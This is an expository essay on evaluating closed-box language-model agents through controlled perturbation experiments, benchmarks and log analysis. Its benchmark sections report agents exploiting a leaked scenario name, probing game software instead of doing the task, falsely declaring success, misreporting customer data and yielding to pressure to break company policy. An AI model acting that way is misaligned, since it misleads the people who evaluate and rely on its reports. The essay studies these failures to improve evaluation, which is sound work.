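# Studying closed-box language-model agents by changing what they observe

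## How experiments on a closed-box agent work

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives information, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Researchers call an agent closed-box when they can study it only through its inputs and outputs. This is usually because the company that runs the model withholds its weights, the learned numbers the model uses to compute its answers. Sometimes the weights are public, but the computation is still too hard to read. In both cases, researchers can still run experiments. They change one piece of the information the agent receives, keep the task the same, run the agent repeatedly with and without the change, and compare what it does.

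Most work of this kind on language-model agents dates from 2025 and 2026, but it draws on two older practices. Engineers use system identification to learn how an unfamiliar machine responds, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted the controlled experiment from psychology and biology.

### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model and a harness, which is ordinary computer code wrapped around the model. The harness builds the prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the work, and repeats the cycle without a person stepping in.

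Suppose a user asks an office agent to move Thursday's budget meeting to another time that day. The harness first assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the descriptions of two tools (one reads calendars, the other changes bookings), a note in memory from an earlier session, and the user's request. The model responds with a call to the calendar tool. The harness runs the call, which shows that everyone is free at 11:00 and 15:00, and adds the result to the record. With this longer record as its input, the model tries to book 15:00, but the booking tool returns an error because the room is occupied. The model then books 11:00, and the user gets a confirmation. The full record, with every observation and action in order, is the run's trajectory.

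Information entered this run at five points, and a researcher could alter any of them:

| Point of entry | In the example | A possible perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | No meetings before nine | State the same rule in other words |
| Tool descriptions | What the booking tool can do | Omit that it can also cancel meetings |
| Memory | A colleague prefers afternoons | Delete the note, or reverse it |
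| User's request | Move the budget meeting | Add that the matter is urgent |
| Tool results | Two free slots; an occupied room | Report only one free slot |

Web pages, files and camera images usually arrive as tool results too. Unlike the other entries, tool results keep arriving during a run, and each one depends on what the agent has just done. A small change early in a run can therefore alter everything the agent sees afterwards.

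Researchers can vary more than the information an agent receives. *LLM Agents as Programmable Subjects* (2025), which proposes treating agents somewhat as biologists treat laboratory rats, lists seven components of an experimental subject: the base model, the way prompting or training shapes it, its tools, its memory, its environment, its constraints and its goals. Swapping the base model or the goal is a legitimate experiment, but it changes which agent is acting or what it is trying to do, while changing only the agent's information keeps both the same.

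### Why researchers work from outside

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied a robot that used a language model to choose its moves. They give two reasons for treating the system as opaque. First, the providers of the most capable models do not release the weights. Second, the robot's success or failure depends on how perception, reasoning and the physical surroundings interact, so nobody can attribute a result to the model's reasoning alone.

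Even if every provider published its weights, an agent's behavior would still depend on the model, the harness and the environment together. If the office agent double-books a room, the model may have misread the calendar, the calendar may have been out of date, or the harness may have cut the relevant line from a long record to save space. Weights describe only the model, so researchers have to run the whole system to find out what it does.

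### System identification

In *Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung describes system identification as building mathematical models of dynamic systems from observed input-output data. In a dynamic system, the present output depends on the past, as a room's temperature depends on how long the heating has been on. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, divide the procedure into four components: the data, a set of candidate models, an estimation method, and validation.

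Take a small system whose output depends on its last two inputs:

y(t) = a₁·u(t−1) + a₂·u(t−2)

Here u is the input, y the output, and a₁ and a₂ are unknown numbers. The engineer first chooses a series of inputs and records the outputs. Each pair of values for a₁ and a₂ gives one candidate model. To estimate a₁ and a₂, the engineer finds the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded outputs. To validate the fitted equation, the engineer feeds the system new inputs and checks whether the equation predicts the new outputs. If it does not, the engineer tries another set of models or runs a better experiment.

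The choice of inputs determines what anyone can learn. Suppose the engineer holds the input at 1 and the output settles at 5. The engineer then learns only that a₁ + a₂ = 5, which fits 2 and 3, 5 and 0, or −1 and 6. More readings at the same input would not help, but a single pulse would. If the engineer sets the input to 1 for one step and to 0 before and after, the output is a₁ at the next step and a₂ at the one after that. The input has to vary enough to bring out every feature of interest, a requirement engineers call persistency of excitation.

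An agent experiment can fail in this way. If the colleague in the memory note prefers afternoons, and the only free slot in every test is also in the afternoon, we can't tell whether the agent chose 15:00 because of the note, the calendar or both. To separate these influences, some tests must have a note and a calendar that favor different times. *Experiment Design*, a chapter of a textbook on system identification, gives a practical reason for planning such tests early. An engineer can try different models and methods at the computer, but changing the data requires a new experiment.

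Schoukens and Ljung warn against extrapolating from measurements of a nonlinear system unless some physical insight supports it. The warning applies to language models, which no one supposes are linear. The equation above describes a flat plane, which a few points determine completely. A nonlinear system corresponds to a curved surface of unknown shape, so measurements in one region don't show its shape elsewhere.

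Ljung is just as cautious about good fits, because a flexible enough model can match almost any data it was tuned on. The real test is how well it predicts new data. One standard approximation puts the expected squared error on new data at (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times the error on the tuning data, where d is the number of adjustable coefficients and N the number of observations. With 100 observations, the error should grow by about 22% for a model with 10 coefficients and triple for one with 50.

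### What probing keeps and what it drops

Zenkri and Brock call their approach behavioural probing and say it was inspired by the logic of system identification. As in system identification, they chose the inputs and recorded the outputs. They varied observation fidelity, meaning how faithfully the agent's observations represent the true state of its surroundings, and measured how the agent's behaviour changed. They did not estimate an explicit dynamical model, which would have given them an equation for predicting the agent's next move, and most agent experiments from 2025 and 2026 also omit this step.

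Researchers have good reason not to fit an equation, because the inputs are sentences, images and error messages, which have no natural numerical scale, and nobody has a short list of equations that might plausibly describe a language model's true behaviour. But a fitted equation would make predictions for inputs that nobody has tried, and new data could refute them. A probe shows only a difference between the conditions the researcher ran. To learn whether that difference holds for another task or model, the researcher has to run those too.

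Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, borrowed from system identification in a different way. Social scientists simulate the spread of opinions with simple formulas, and some had begun to replace the formulas with language models that play the individuals. To check whether the models carried out the intended rule, Ju and colleagues used an established simulation as a reference. In that simulation, each person's opinion is a number. At every step, it moves to the average opinion of those neighbours whose opinions are close enough to the person's own.

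At each step, the researchers turned the numbers into text, let the language model read its neighbours' posts and update its view, and turned the resulting text back into a number. The simulation error is the difference between that number and the reference simulation's number. They also measured errors in the two translations separately, because these could be mistaken for errors in the model's social behaviour. Finally, they compared the results with those of random agents and agents that always answered zero.

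With the original prompts, the language model followed the reference fairly well. One of these prompts asked whether a post's opinion had the value 1, with −1 as the alternative. When it was reworded to ask whether the value was 1 or −1, the share of opinions that landed on the wrong side rose from 11.8% to 44.0% in a fully connected group of 20 simulated people. With half of the possible connections in place, the same rewording raised the share only from 15.5% to 18.4%. The models were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, long since superseded, so the percentages describe older models, but the design is still usable.

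Ju and colleagues had a correct answer at every step, which a researcher probing an agent usually lacks. No formula gives the right next action for an agent that is debugging a program or rearranging a meeting, so the researcher compares the agent with itself under another condition. This standard is weaker because the agent may be wrong in both conditions, but it is more sensitive to some changes. Ju and colleagues defined sensitivity to a prompt as the difference between two average errors, so two prompts that produced equally many errors in different places would give a sensitivity of zero. Comparing the outputs directly would reveal the change.

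### Manipulation and control

Zenkri and Brock refer to Paul Cohen's textbook *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence* for the design of their comparisons. In the chapter *Basic Issues in Experiment Design*, Cohen (1995) distinguishes manipulation experiments from observation experiments. In a manipulation experiment, the researcher sets a factor (the independent variable) and records its effect on a result (the dependent variable). In an observation experiment, the researcher cannot set the factor and can only sort existing cases by it. For example, researchers may not assign people to smoke, so studies of smoking and cancer have to compare people who already smoke with people who do not.

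Agent logs make observational studies easy. A researcher might find that the office agent makes more mistakes in runs where it reads the calendar twice. The second reading might confuse the agent, or difficult requests might lead to both second readings and mistakes. It would be hard to tell which by sorting more logs, but the researcher could find out whether the second reading causes mistakes by inserting one into a random half of the runs. Such experiments are convenient to run on closed-box agents because the researcher controls most of what they observe.

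A manipulation still needs a comparison. In *The Concept of Control*, Cohen recalls cleaning his bench as a child with a mixture of copper sulfate and water. He believed he had invented a cleanser until his father suggested trying water alone. Cohen also describes an AIDS study in which British scientists gave four macaques a vaccine made from human cells that they had infected with SIV, a relative of HIV, and then inactivated. Three of the four resisted the live virus. The team only later gave four other monkeys the same type of cells without any virus, and two of those also resisted it. Everyone had assumed that the viral component protected the monkeys, but the cells were a confound, a second difference between the treated and untreated animals that could explain the result.

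Cohen's rule is that the control and treatment conditions should be identical except for the independent variable. This requires care when the conditions differ in text. If a researcher replaces the true calendar entry with a false one twice as long, any change in behaviour may come from the length. A suitable control would replace the true entry with another true one as long as the false one. Cohen concedes that direct controls cover only the alternative explanations that researchers find plausible at the time, and random assignment has to deal with the rest.

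*LLM Agents as Programmable Subjects* lists further conditions for experiments on agents. The logs must capture enough of the process. The researcher must assign changes at random, independently of anything unmeasured that could affect the outcome. Cosmetic rewording must not alter the thing under study, which is hard to take for granted given the results of Ju and colleagues. And the model must not change during a trial through an unannounced update. An update between trials can also confound the comparison, for example if all the control runs take place on Monday, the provider changes the model on Wednesday, and all the perturbed runs take place on Thursday. Alternating the two conditions guards against this.

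A sound comparison can also fail because the task is too easy or too hard. In *Ceiling and Floor Effects*, Cohen describes a test in which judges gave Mycin, an early medical program, about 65% of the available marks, and human experts about the same. Because either could have scored higher, this is evidence that they were roughly equal. If both had scored 100%, the test could not have shown which was better. Cohen also describes a planner for fighting simulated forest fires, where a new scheduling method cut the average time from 20 hours to 19.5. Driving bulldozers, cutting firebreaks and other work that no schedule could shorten took 19 hours, so this small reduction was half of the most that scheduling could save. Similarly, perturbations cannot raise an agent's success rate if it succeeds in every run with accurate information, or lower it if it fails in every one.

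Small trial runs, or pilots, expose such problems, as well as plain bugs, before the expensive runs begin. Cohen reports in *Pilot Experiments* that his program fought the oldest fire first in about half of the trials where it was meant to fight the youngest first, because simulated watchtowers sometimes failed to report a fire. The equivalent check for an agent is to read some trajectories and confirm that the altered information reached the model.

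These experiments are meant to explain behavior. In *The Purposes of Experiments*, Cohen uses the term "face value experiments" for comparisons that only determine which of two systems is faster. He writes that their results rarely interest anyone except the experimenters. In *Empirical Methods*, a set of lecture slides based on Cohen's, Bundy suggests that a good hypothesis contains the word "because".

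The slides follow one such hypothesis through several failures. Two methods distribute jobs around a ring of processors. KOSO passes a job to either neighbour arbitrarily, and KOSO* passes it to the less busy one. The hypothesis was that KOSO takes longer because KOSO* balances the load better. In the first experiment, KOSO was slightly faster, but not significantly, with a mean time of 2,825 against 2,935 for KOSO*. Queue records showed that processors almost never ran out of work, so better balance had nothing to improve. A second experiment, with rings of 3 to 20 processors, also found no significant difference, this time because run time depended far more on problem size and the number of processors than on the method. When the researchers divided each run time by the best possible time for that problem, the averages were 1.61 for KOSO and 1.40 for KOSO*. If the methods were equal, a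 gap that large would turn up in fewer than 2% of experiments.

Tasks for agents vary in difficulty at least as much as those scheduling problems did. Researchers usually deal with this by running every task in both conditions and comparing the results task by task. Like the division, this is meant to keep differences between tasks from affecting the comparison.

A tightly controlled experiment can still be irrelevant, a problem Cohen discusses in *Ecological Validity*. Psychologists had worried that they were giving people images and tasks that occur only in the laboratory. The AI researcher Steve Hanks made the same complaint about a popular artificial test world, in which the agent had at most four basic actions and perfect, free information. Cohen again says the best protection is a research question that others share.

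### Tests of behaviour

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) similarly argued for behavioural studies of language-model agents in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They want researchers to study agents as scientists study animals and people, through systematic observation, perturbation and interpretation of what they do. They treat the agent in its environment as the unit of study, since behaviour arises from the interaction between the two.

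*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives the fuller version of the argument and defines a behavioural test. An agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. M(π) is its score on the task, and φ(π) is a property that somebody cares about, such as the strategy it follows. If two policies have the same M but different φ, then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test is a further measure B, computed from trajectories, that must differ whenever φ differs. In one example, two customer-service agents both have customers who all say they are satisfied, but one agent asks questions and works towards a solution, while the other gives a refund at once. To tell them apart, the researcher sends simulated customers with increasingly difficult complaints and counts the turns of conversation. If the count stays the same for every complaint, the agent is probably following a script.

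The definition is useful, but it requires only that B differ when φ differs. B can also differ for other reasons. For example, two agents with the same strategy may need different numbers of turns because one writes shorter messages, and Cohen's controls have to rule that out. The definition also covers all policies, while an actual experiment can separate only those that behave differently on the inputs tried. The paper argues for a programme using invented illustrations and reports no new experiment. How badly a success rate can mislead when researchers already know what is wrong with an agent is a separate empirical question.

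Cherep and colleagues conclude from the history of behaviourism, the school of psychology that admitted only stimuli and responses, that studying only inputs and outputs limits understanding. They expect behavioural tests to complement interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computation. The tests find a pattern, and if the weights are available, interpretability researchers can then show how the model produces it. Cherep and colleagues also caution, based on the study of animals, that failing to detect a capacity does not establish that it is absent.

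### Repeated trials and confidence intervals

Two runs of the same agent, on the same task and with the same starting prompt, often end differently. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely options, but researchers cannot always change it. Zenkri and Brock's robot used OpenAI's o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1, so they ran ten independent trials in each condition. Results also vary because web pages change and robot hands slip.

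The loop then amplifies small differences. Schoukens and Ljung distinguish measurement noise, which affects only the reading of an output, from process noise, which enters the system and affects what happens next. Averaging may not remove the effect of process noise. Suppose noise adds or subtracts 1 from a system's input with equal probability, and the system then squares the result. For an input of 2, the outputs are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5, but without noise the output would be 4. An agent's random choices resemble process noise because a choice at one step changes what the agent observes at the next. Averaging over many runs therefore shows how the agent behaves with its randomness included, not how it would behave without it.

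A success rate from a handful of runs is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. In the trials with o1, the success rate reached 80%, or eight runs out of ten. The simplest textbook formula for the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. For eight out of ten, this gives 55% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 49% to 94%. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the interval would shrink to about 71% to 87%. Ten times as many runs make the interval roughly a third as wide, because its width is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

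If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate, which is the rate that an unlimited number of runs under the same condition would approach. An interval of 49% to 94% does not mean that 95% of future batches will score in that range, or that the rate would carry over to another task.

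Comparisons need more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs with accurate information and in five of ten with one fact altered. If someone dealt those 13 successes and 7 failures at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least that much about 35% of the time, so the experiment is compatible with both a large effect and no effect. Computing an interval for the difference itself is better than checking whether the separate intervals for the two success rates overlap, since those can overlap even when the difference is real.

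What counts as a repetition also matters. Twenty steps within one run are not twenty independent trials, because each step depends on those before it. A hundred runs of one task give a precise rate for that task but little evidence about others. More runs also don't remove a confound. If the altered calendar entry was twice as long as the original, even a thousand runs can't separate the effect of its length from the effect of its content.

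## What a success rate misses when the fault is known

Cherep and colleagues used invented agents to argue that two agents can earn the same score and behave quite differently. Studies from 2026 provide real cases, in which researchers either planted a fault or traced one afterwards and could then check how well the success rate reflected it. In one study, the fault barely changed the rate. In another, the fault raised it, and in a third, many runs counted as successes even though the agent had broken the rules or misinformed the customer.

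### Damage to one part of an agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, damaged a working agent that takes food and drink orders. Much of the agent is ordinary harness code that matches a customer's words to menu items, filters out off-topic requests and splits long orders into parts. The intact agent passed all 238 tests, which were grouped by the part of the agent they check. The researchers then disabled one part at a time and reran the tests.

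Eleven of the 238 tests check the off-topic filter. When the filter was disabled and let every request through, four of the eleven (36%) failed. The other seven presumably check that ordinary requests get through. No other test failed, so the overall pass rate fell by 4/238, or 1.7 percentage points. In general, if n of N tests check a part and a fraction f of those n fail, the overall rate falls by f × n/N, plus any drop from failures in other tests. Even if all eleven filter tests had failed, the overall rate would have fallen by only 4.6 points.

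| Disabled part | Tests of that part | Failed there | Failed elsewhere | Fall for that part (points) | Fall overall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-topic filter | 11 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 1.7 |
| Signals of the customer's intent | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Decision to escalate a request | 16 | 8 | 3 | 50 | 4.6 |
| Screening of harmful input | 19 | 12 | 0 | 63 | 5.0 |
| Rewriting of the customer's wording | 15 | 12 | 2 | 80 | 5.9 |
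| Splitting of a request into parts | 11 | 10 | 4 | 91 | 5.9 |
| Matching of words to menu items | 21 | 20 | 43 | 95 | 26.5 |

The counts of failed tests follow from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report. They concede that the large falls were almost guaranteed, because they wrote each group of tests to check one part. The small number of other failures is more informative, since it means that a fall in one group points to the part that needs repair. Menu matching is the exception, because many other parts depend on it and damaging it clearly lowered the overall success rate.

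How far the overall pass rate falls depends on how many tests the team happened to write for each part. The second business, a Starbucks menu in Singapore, had only 16 tests, and the same kinds of damage lowered its overall rate by 6 to 38 points. The rate also doesn't measure the share of customers who got what they ordered, because none of these tests calls the language model. If every order passed through a part that only eleven tests check, customers would notice the damage much sooner than one would expect from the pass rate.

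Without a language model in the loop, the tests give the same result every time, so a fall of 1.7 points here is exactly four failed tests and cannot be noise. In live runs, a fall of that size could be noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of their results, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A fall of 1.7 points could not be told apart from noise of that size, while a fall of 5.9 usually could. They calculate that detecting a change of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and a change of 1 point about 36, a calculation cited in *Identical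 Runs, Different Results* (2026).

Records of behaviour can be more sensitive than pass rates. In 7,605 trials with five models, *AgentAssay* (2026) compared "behavioural fingerprints" of agents before and after a change. This method had an 86% chance of detecting that an agent had got worse in cases where pass/fail results had no chance of detecting it.

The ordering agent had also had a real fault. Its engineers tightened a rule to stop it from placing orders that customers had not confirmed, but they made the rule too strict. For a time, a customer's explicit "confirm" produced no order in about half of the rounds. A language model that graded live conversations barely detected the change, and only people reading the conversations found it. Checking the database for the order would probably have exposed a fault this large, so I think the incident is stronger evidence against that grader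 than against success rates.

The component tests would have missed it too, because the suite had no tests for the part responsible. The suite does list such parts as uncovered, though, instead of giving them 100%. When Zhang and colleagues recreated two other faults from the agent's history, no test result changed. Their experiment shows that an average can hide a known fault, but not that component tests will find a fault nobody has thought of.

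The team nearly reported an effect that did not exist. In an early version of the experiment, orders left over from one pass through the tests made unrelated tests fail in the next, whichever part was disabled. The team noticed only after running the undamaged agent twice and getting different results. Any perturbation experiment can include this simple check.

### A leak that raised the score

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which an agent designs a drone. The agent distributes protection among seven components, sends out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and then submits a final design. Its score is the percentage of drones that survive when 1,000 are sent out with that design, and in most of the 14 scenarios it needs 75% to win.

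The obvious reading of the data is often wrong. In one group of scenarios, the best design leaves the drone's antenna unprotected, because a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. But many surviving drones return with damaged antennas, which seems to be a reason to strengthen the antenna.

In early runs, some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed. The researchers traced this to their own software, which returned the scenario's internal name along with the permitted design choices. From the name "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift", one agent inferred that conditions would change between exploration and the final test. Thirteen models repeated a hidden name in their reports, at rates ranging from 20% of trials for Grok-4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1. Survival in those trials averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than in trials run after the researchers removed the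 name, with differences of 9 to 28 points depending on the model. For GLM-5.1, survival was 94% with the name and 66% without it.

Chen and colleagues calculate that even the best design survives only 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the scenario. If they are right, knowing the trap cannot fully explain GLM-5.1's 94% success rate. But anyone who saw only that rate would have concluded that the model had worked out how the game functions.

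The comparison is also confounded because the researchers masked the name and, at the same time, closed administrative routes through which agents could read the game's configuration. They assigned trials to the leaked group by whether the agent mentioned the name, not at random, so a trial in which the agent used the name without mentioning it would have counted as clean. The leak clearly distorted the scores, but 18.5 points is a rough estimate of the effect of the name itself.

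The survival averages leave out some of this probing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with command-line access, often explored the game's software instead of testing drones, and many of its runs never produced a valid final design. The researchers counted those runs as failures but excluded them from the averages.

In 39 other sessions, the agent declared success but its final design fell clearly short of the threshold, so only the measured survival rate was reliable. gpt-oss-120b described its batch as "comfortably above the 75% success threshold", but 49.5% of the drones survived. MiniMax-M2 expressed confidence in a design that scored 31.9%. With 30 models, 14 scenarios, three trials and two ways of running the agent, there should have been 2,520 sessions, so this happened in about 1.5% of them. At least one declaration, by GLM-4.7, was an overconfident forecast rather than a false report, because the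 agent had not yet seen the final result.

### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for faults in runs that had already passed. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent has a database and a written company policy, and whether it passes depends largely on the state of the database at the end. Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but violates at least one of six conditions:

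- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are true.
- Its claims about its own actions match what it did.
- The data it reports match what its tools returned.
- It respects the customer's explicit wishes.
- It answers the customer's direct questions, or explains why it can't.

Procedure-Aware Evaluation scores each condition as 1 or 0 and multiplies these scores by the benchmark's own score, which is also 1 or 0, so a single violation turns a pass into a failure.

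| Agent's model | Tasks | Success rate | Success rate with all six conditions | Share of passes disqualified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

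Of the two weaker models, Mistral-Large-3 had the higher success rate on the shop tasks, but Kimi-K2-Thinking did better when the six conditions were also applied. The conditions lowered consistency even more. GPT-5 passed 58% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation in any attempt.

In one airline task, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, so the run passed. In another task, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the correct flights but gave the departure time as 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

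Part of the fall comes from requiring a run to meet all six conditions. An agent that met each one in 95% of its passing runs, independently of the others, would keep 0.95⁶, or 74%, of its passes, which is about the share GPT-5 kept. The method also treats all violations alike, so a policy statement without a source disqualifies a run just as an invented flight does. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would probably narrow the gap between the two rates.

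GPT-5 judged the semantic conditions, including for its own runs. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that it had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 124, which is good evidence that most of the violations are real. But they checked only flagged runs, so they could not find violations that GPT-5 missed, and the true share could be higher.

Some runs passed only because of how the benchmark worked. In one, a customer could not cancel her ticket and agreed to buy a new one, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message that gave her confirmation. The agent could not make the booking, and it passed because the database had not changed. If it had made the booking, which the policy allowed, it would have failed.

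### The case for success rates

The 39 false declarations show why researchers check outcomes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript, which may contain the sentence "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Code can check the outcome quickly, cheaply and in the same way every time. Two laboratories that run the same tasks with the same checks can compare their results, which would be harder if each graded conversations in its own way.

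Zhang and colleagues agree that outcomes are still the measure that matters to users, since a customer who asked for coffee cares mainly about getting it. But they object to relying on the overall success rate during development, when engineers need to know which part has broken.

Grading the process can also produce errors. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave research agents a checklist of required steps for each question. On a question about Formula 1 results, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the steps but got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored 84 because it added up the points itself instead of running code. Whether that omission matters depends on the application. The study covered only 20 questions, which is too few to show how often the process score and the correctness of the answer disagree.

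Outcome checks can also be too strict. Anthropic describes a booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, but failed the task as written. The company recommends also grading the transcript in many cases, even when tests can verify the result.

### Why trajectories must be read too

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for reading trajectories. It defines log analysis as the systematic study of everything the agent received, did and produced. People use a benchmark score to judge what an agent can do, whether it would be useful in practice and whether it would be safe, and each of these judgments can be wrong without any change in the score.

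They tried it on the airline tasks of τ-bench, where Cao and colleagues had found runs wrongly marked as passes. The researchers found runs wrongly marked as failures. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read the logs for signs that the benchmark was at fault, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Some required an action that the policy forbade, others had ambiguous instructions, and others had errors in the database or the grading.

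Removing the flawed tasks, which made up half of the benchmark, raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. These averages imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks in all five attempts. Dropping any half with such a low pass rate would nearly double the average, so the case for dropping these tasks rests on the errors that the researchers found in them.

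Kirgis and colleagues also found a difference that the success rates didn't show. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo succeeded consistently at roughly the same rate, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them would want to know that GPT-4 Turbo is much more likely to grant refunds that its policy forbids.

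Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis, including that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut. The leaked name in CausalGame is a good example, since its designers built in the leak without noticing. Another objection is that a success counts however the agent achieved it. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over.

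CausalGame offers some support for this. It compared agents whose exploratory designs had achieved 75% to 85% survival. On average, those whose reports explained the hidden cause did 3.0 points better in the final test, and the others did 4.5 points worse. However, few reports explained the cause, and the language models that graded them agreed only moderately.

The third objection is that reading long logs is expensive and that the language models that read them make mistakes. The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is mixed. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. A separate team at Amazon, checking by hand, agreed with the researchers on 41 of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely reveals more than additional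 runs would. That seems right for finding a fault, but measuring how common the fault is requires labels that people have checked, which raises the cost.

Under the recommended procedure, researchers first decide what they want to learn. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise separates asking whether an agent can solve a task from asking whether the evaluation worked as intended. Researchers then make sure that the logs include the agent's full instructions, write explicit criteria for the behaviour, and compare the automatic labels with human ones on logs that they did not use to develop the criteria. Finally, they count how often the behaviour occurs in passing and in failing runs, because a shortcut that agents take only in failing runs has not inflated the score.

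Gritta and colleagues point out that checking the process requires a full record of what the agent did, including its tool calls. Researchers who run a closed-box model in their own harness have that record, but those who test a finished commercial product may see only its replies.

Zhang and colleagues located damaged parts without reading any trajectories, so "necessary" may be too strong a word for reading them. But they knew where to look and had written tests for those parts. In CausalGame, nobody knew about the leak until the researchers noticed how much the agents' reports contained.

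Reading logs, like any observational study, cannot establish what caused a result. Chen and colleagues had to remove the leaked name and rerun the agents to find out whether it had affected the score.

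## The Lockbox puzzle: better results from less accurate observations

In CausalGame, agents scored higher because they received information they should not have had. More surprisingly, Zenkri and Brock report that the language model in their puzzle-solving robot took longer to solve the puzzle with exact information than with camera images, which it often misread. In a simulation of the same puzzle, a different model succeeded almost three times as often when 40% of the reports about its moves were false.

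The gain in the simulation is too large to be due to chance. Zenkri and Brock suggest that false reports get the agent to stop repeating itself, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

### The puzzle and the robot

A lockbox is a mechanical puzzle whose moving parts block one another. Biologists have tested cockatoos, raccoons, mice and elephants with such boxes. Zenkri and Brock's box has four moving parts, or joints, on a wooden panel: two bars that slide and two handles that turn. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The box opens when the leftmost handle, the target, moves. The agent does not know which joints block which, so it has to infer this by trying to move them.

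Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024), in *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*, describe a five-joint box from the same laboratory. Four of its joints are of the same kinds as those on the newer box, which therefore probably works in much the same way. If we call the joints A to D and the two positions of C left and right, the rules are roughly these:

- A, the target, moves only after B has moved, and only while C is on the right.
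- B moves only after D has moved.
- D moves only while C is on the left.
- C always moves.

The puzzle is hard because C must be on the left to free D and later on the right to free A. If C starts on the left, the shortest solution is D, B, C, A. If it starts on the right, the agent needs one more move.

In the physical experiment, the language model names a joint, and a robot arm with a soft hand grips that joint and tries to move it. The arm then returns to a fixed position so that the camera always photographs the box from the same viewpoint. The model then receives a new observation. Every run starts from the same arrangement and counts as a failure if the target has not moved after 20 moves.

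For comparison, Zenkri and Brock also ran a fixed procedure that Li and colleagues had derived from watching people solve simulated lockboxes. The procedure tries every joint once and sorts them into movable and stuck. It then puts the movable joints into one combination of positions after another, trying the stuck joints each time. It sorts the joints again whenever one becomes free or gets stuck.

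### Camera images and exact states

OpenAI's o1 received one of three kinds of observation: a colour image, a colour image with depth measurements, or an exact list of the joints and their positions. Each kind had ten runs. Zenkri and Brock also counted misreadings, cases where the model misjudged what its last move had changed.

| Observation | Solved | Average misreading rate per run | Misreadings in total | Runs with a misreading |
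| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour image | 8 of 10 | 21.7% | 22 | 10 |
| Colour image with depth | 8 of 10 | 26.8% | 35 | 10 |
| Exact list | 8 of 10 | 4.9% | 6 | 4 |

Even with the exact list, o1 occasionally described a change that contradicted it. The human-inspired procedure, which also worked from exact states, solved the box every time.

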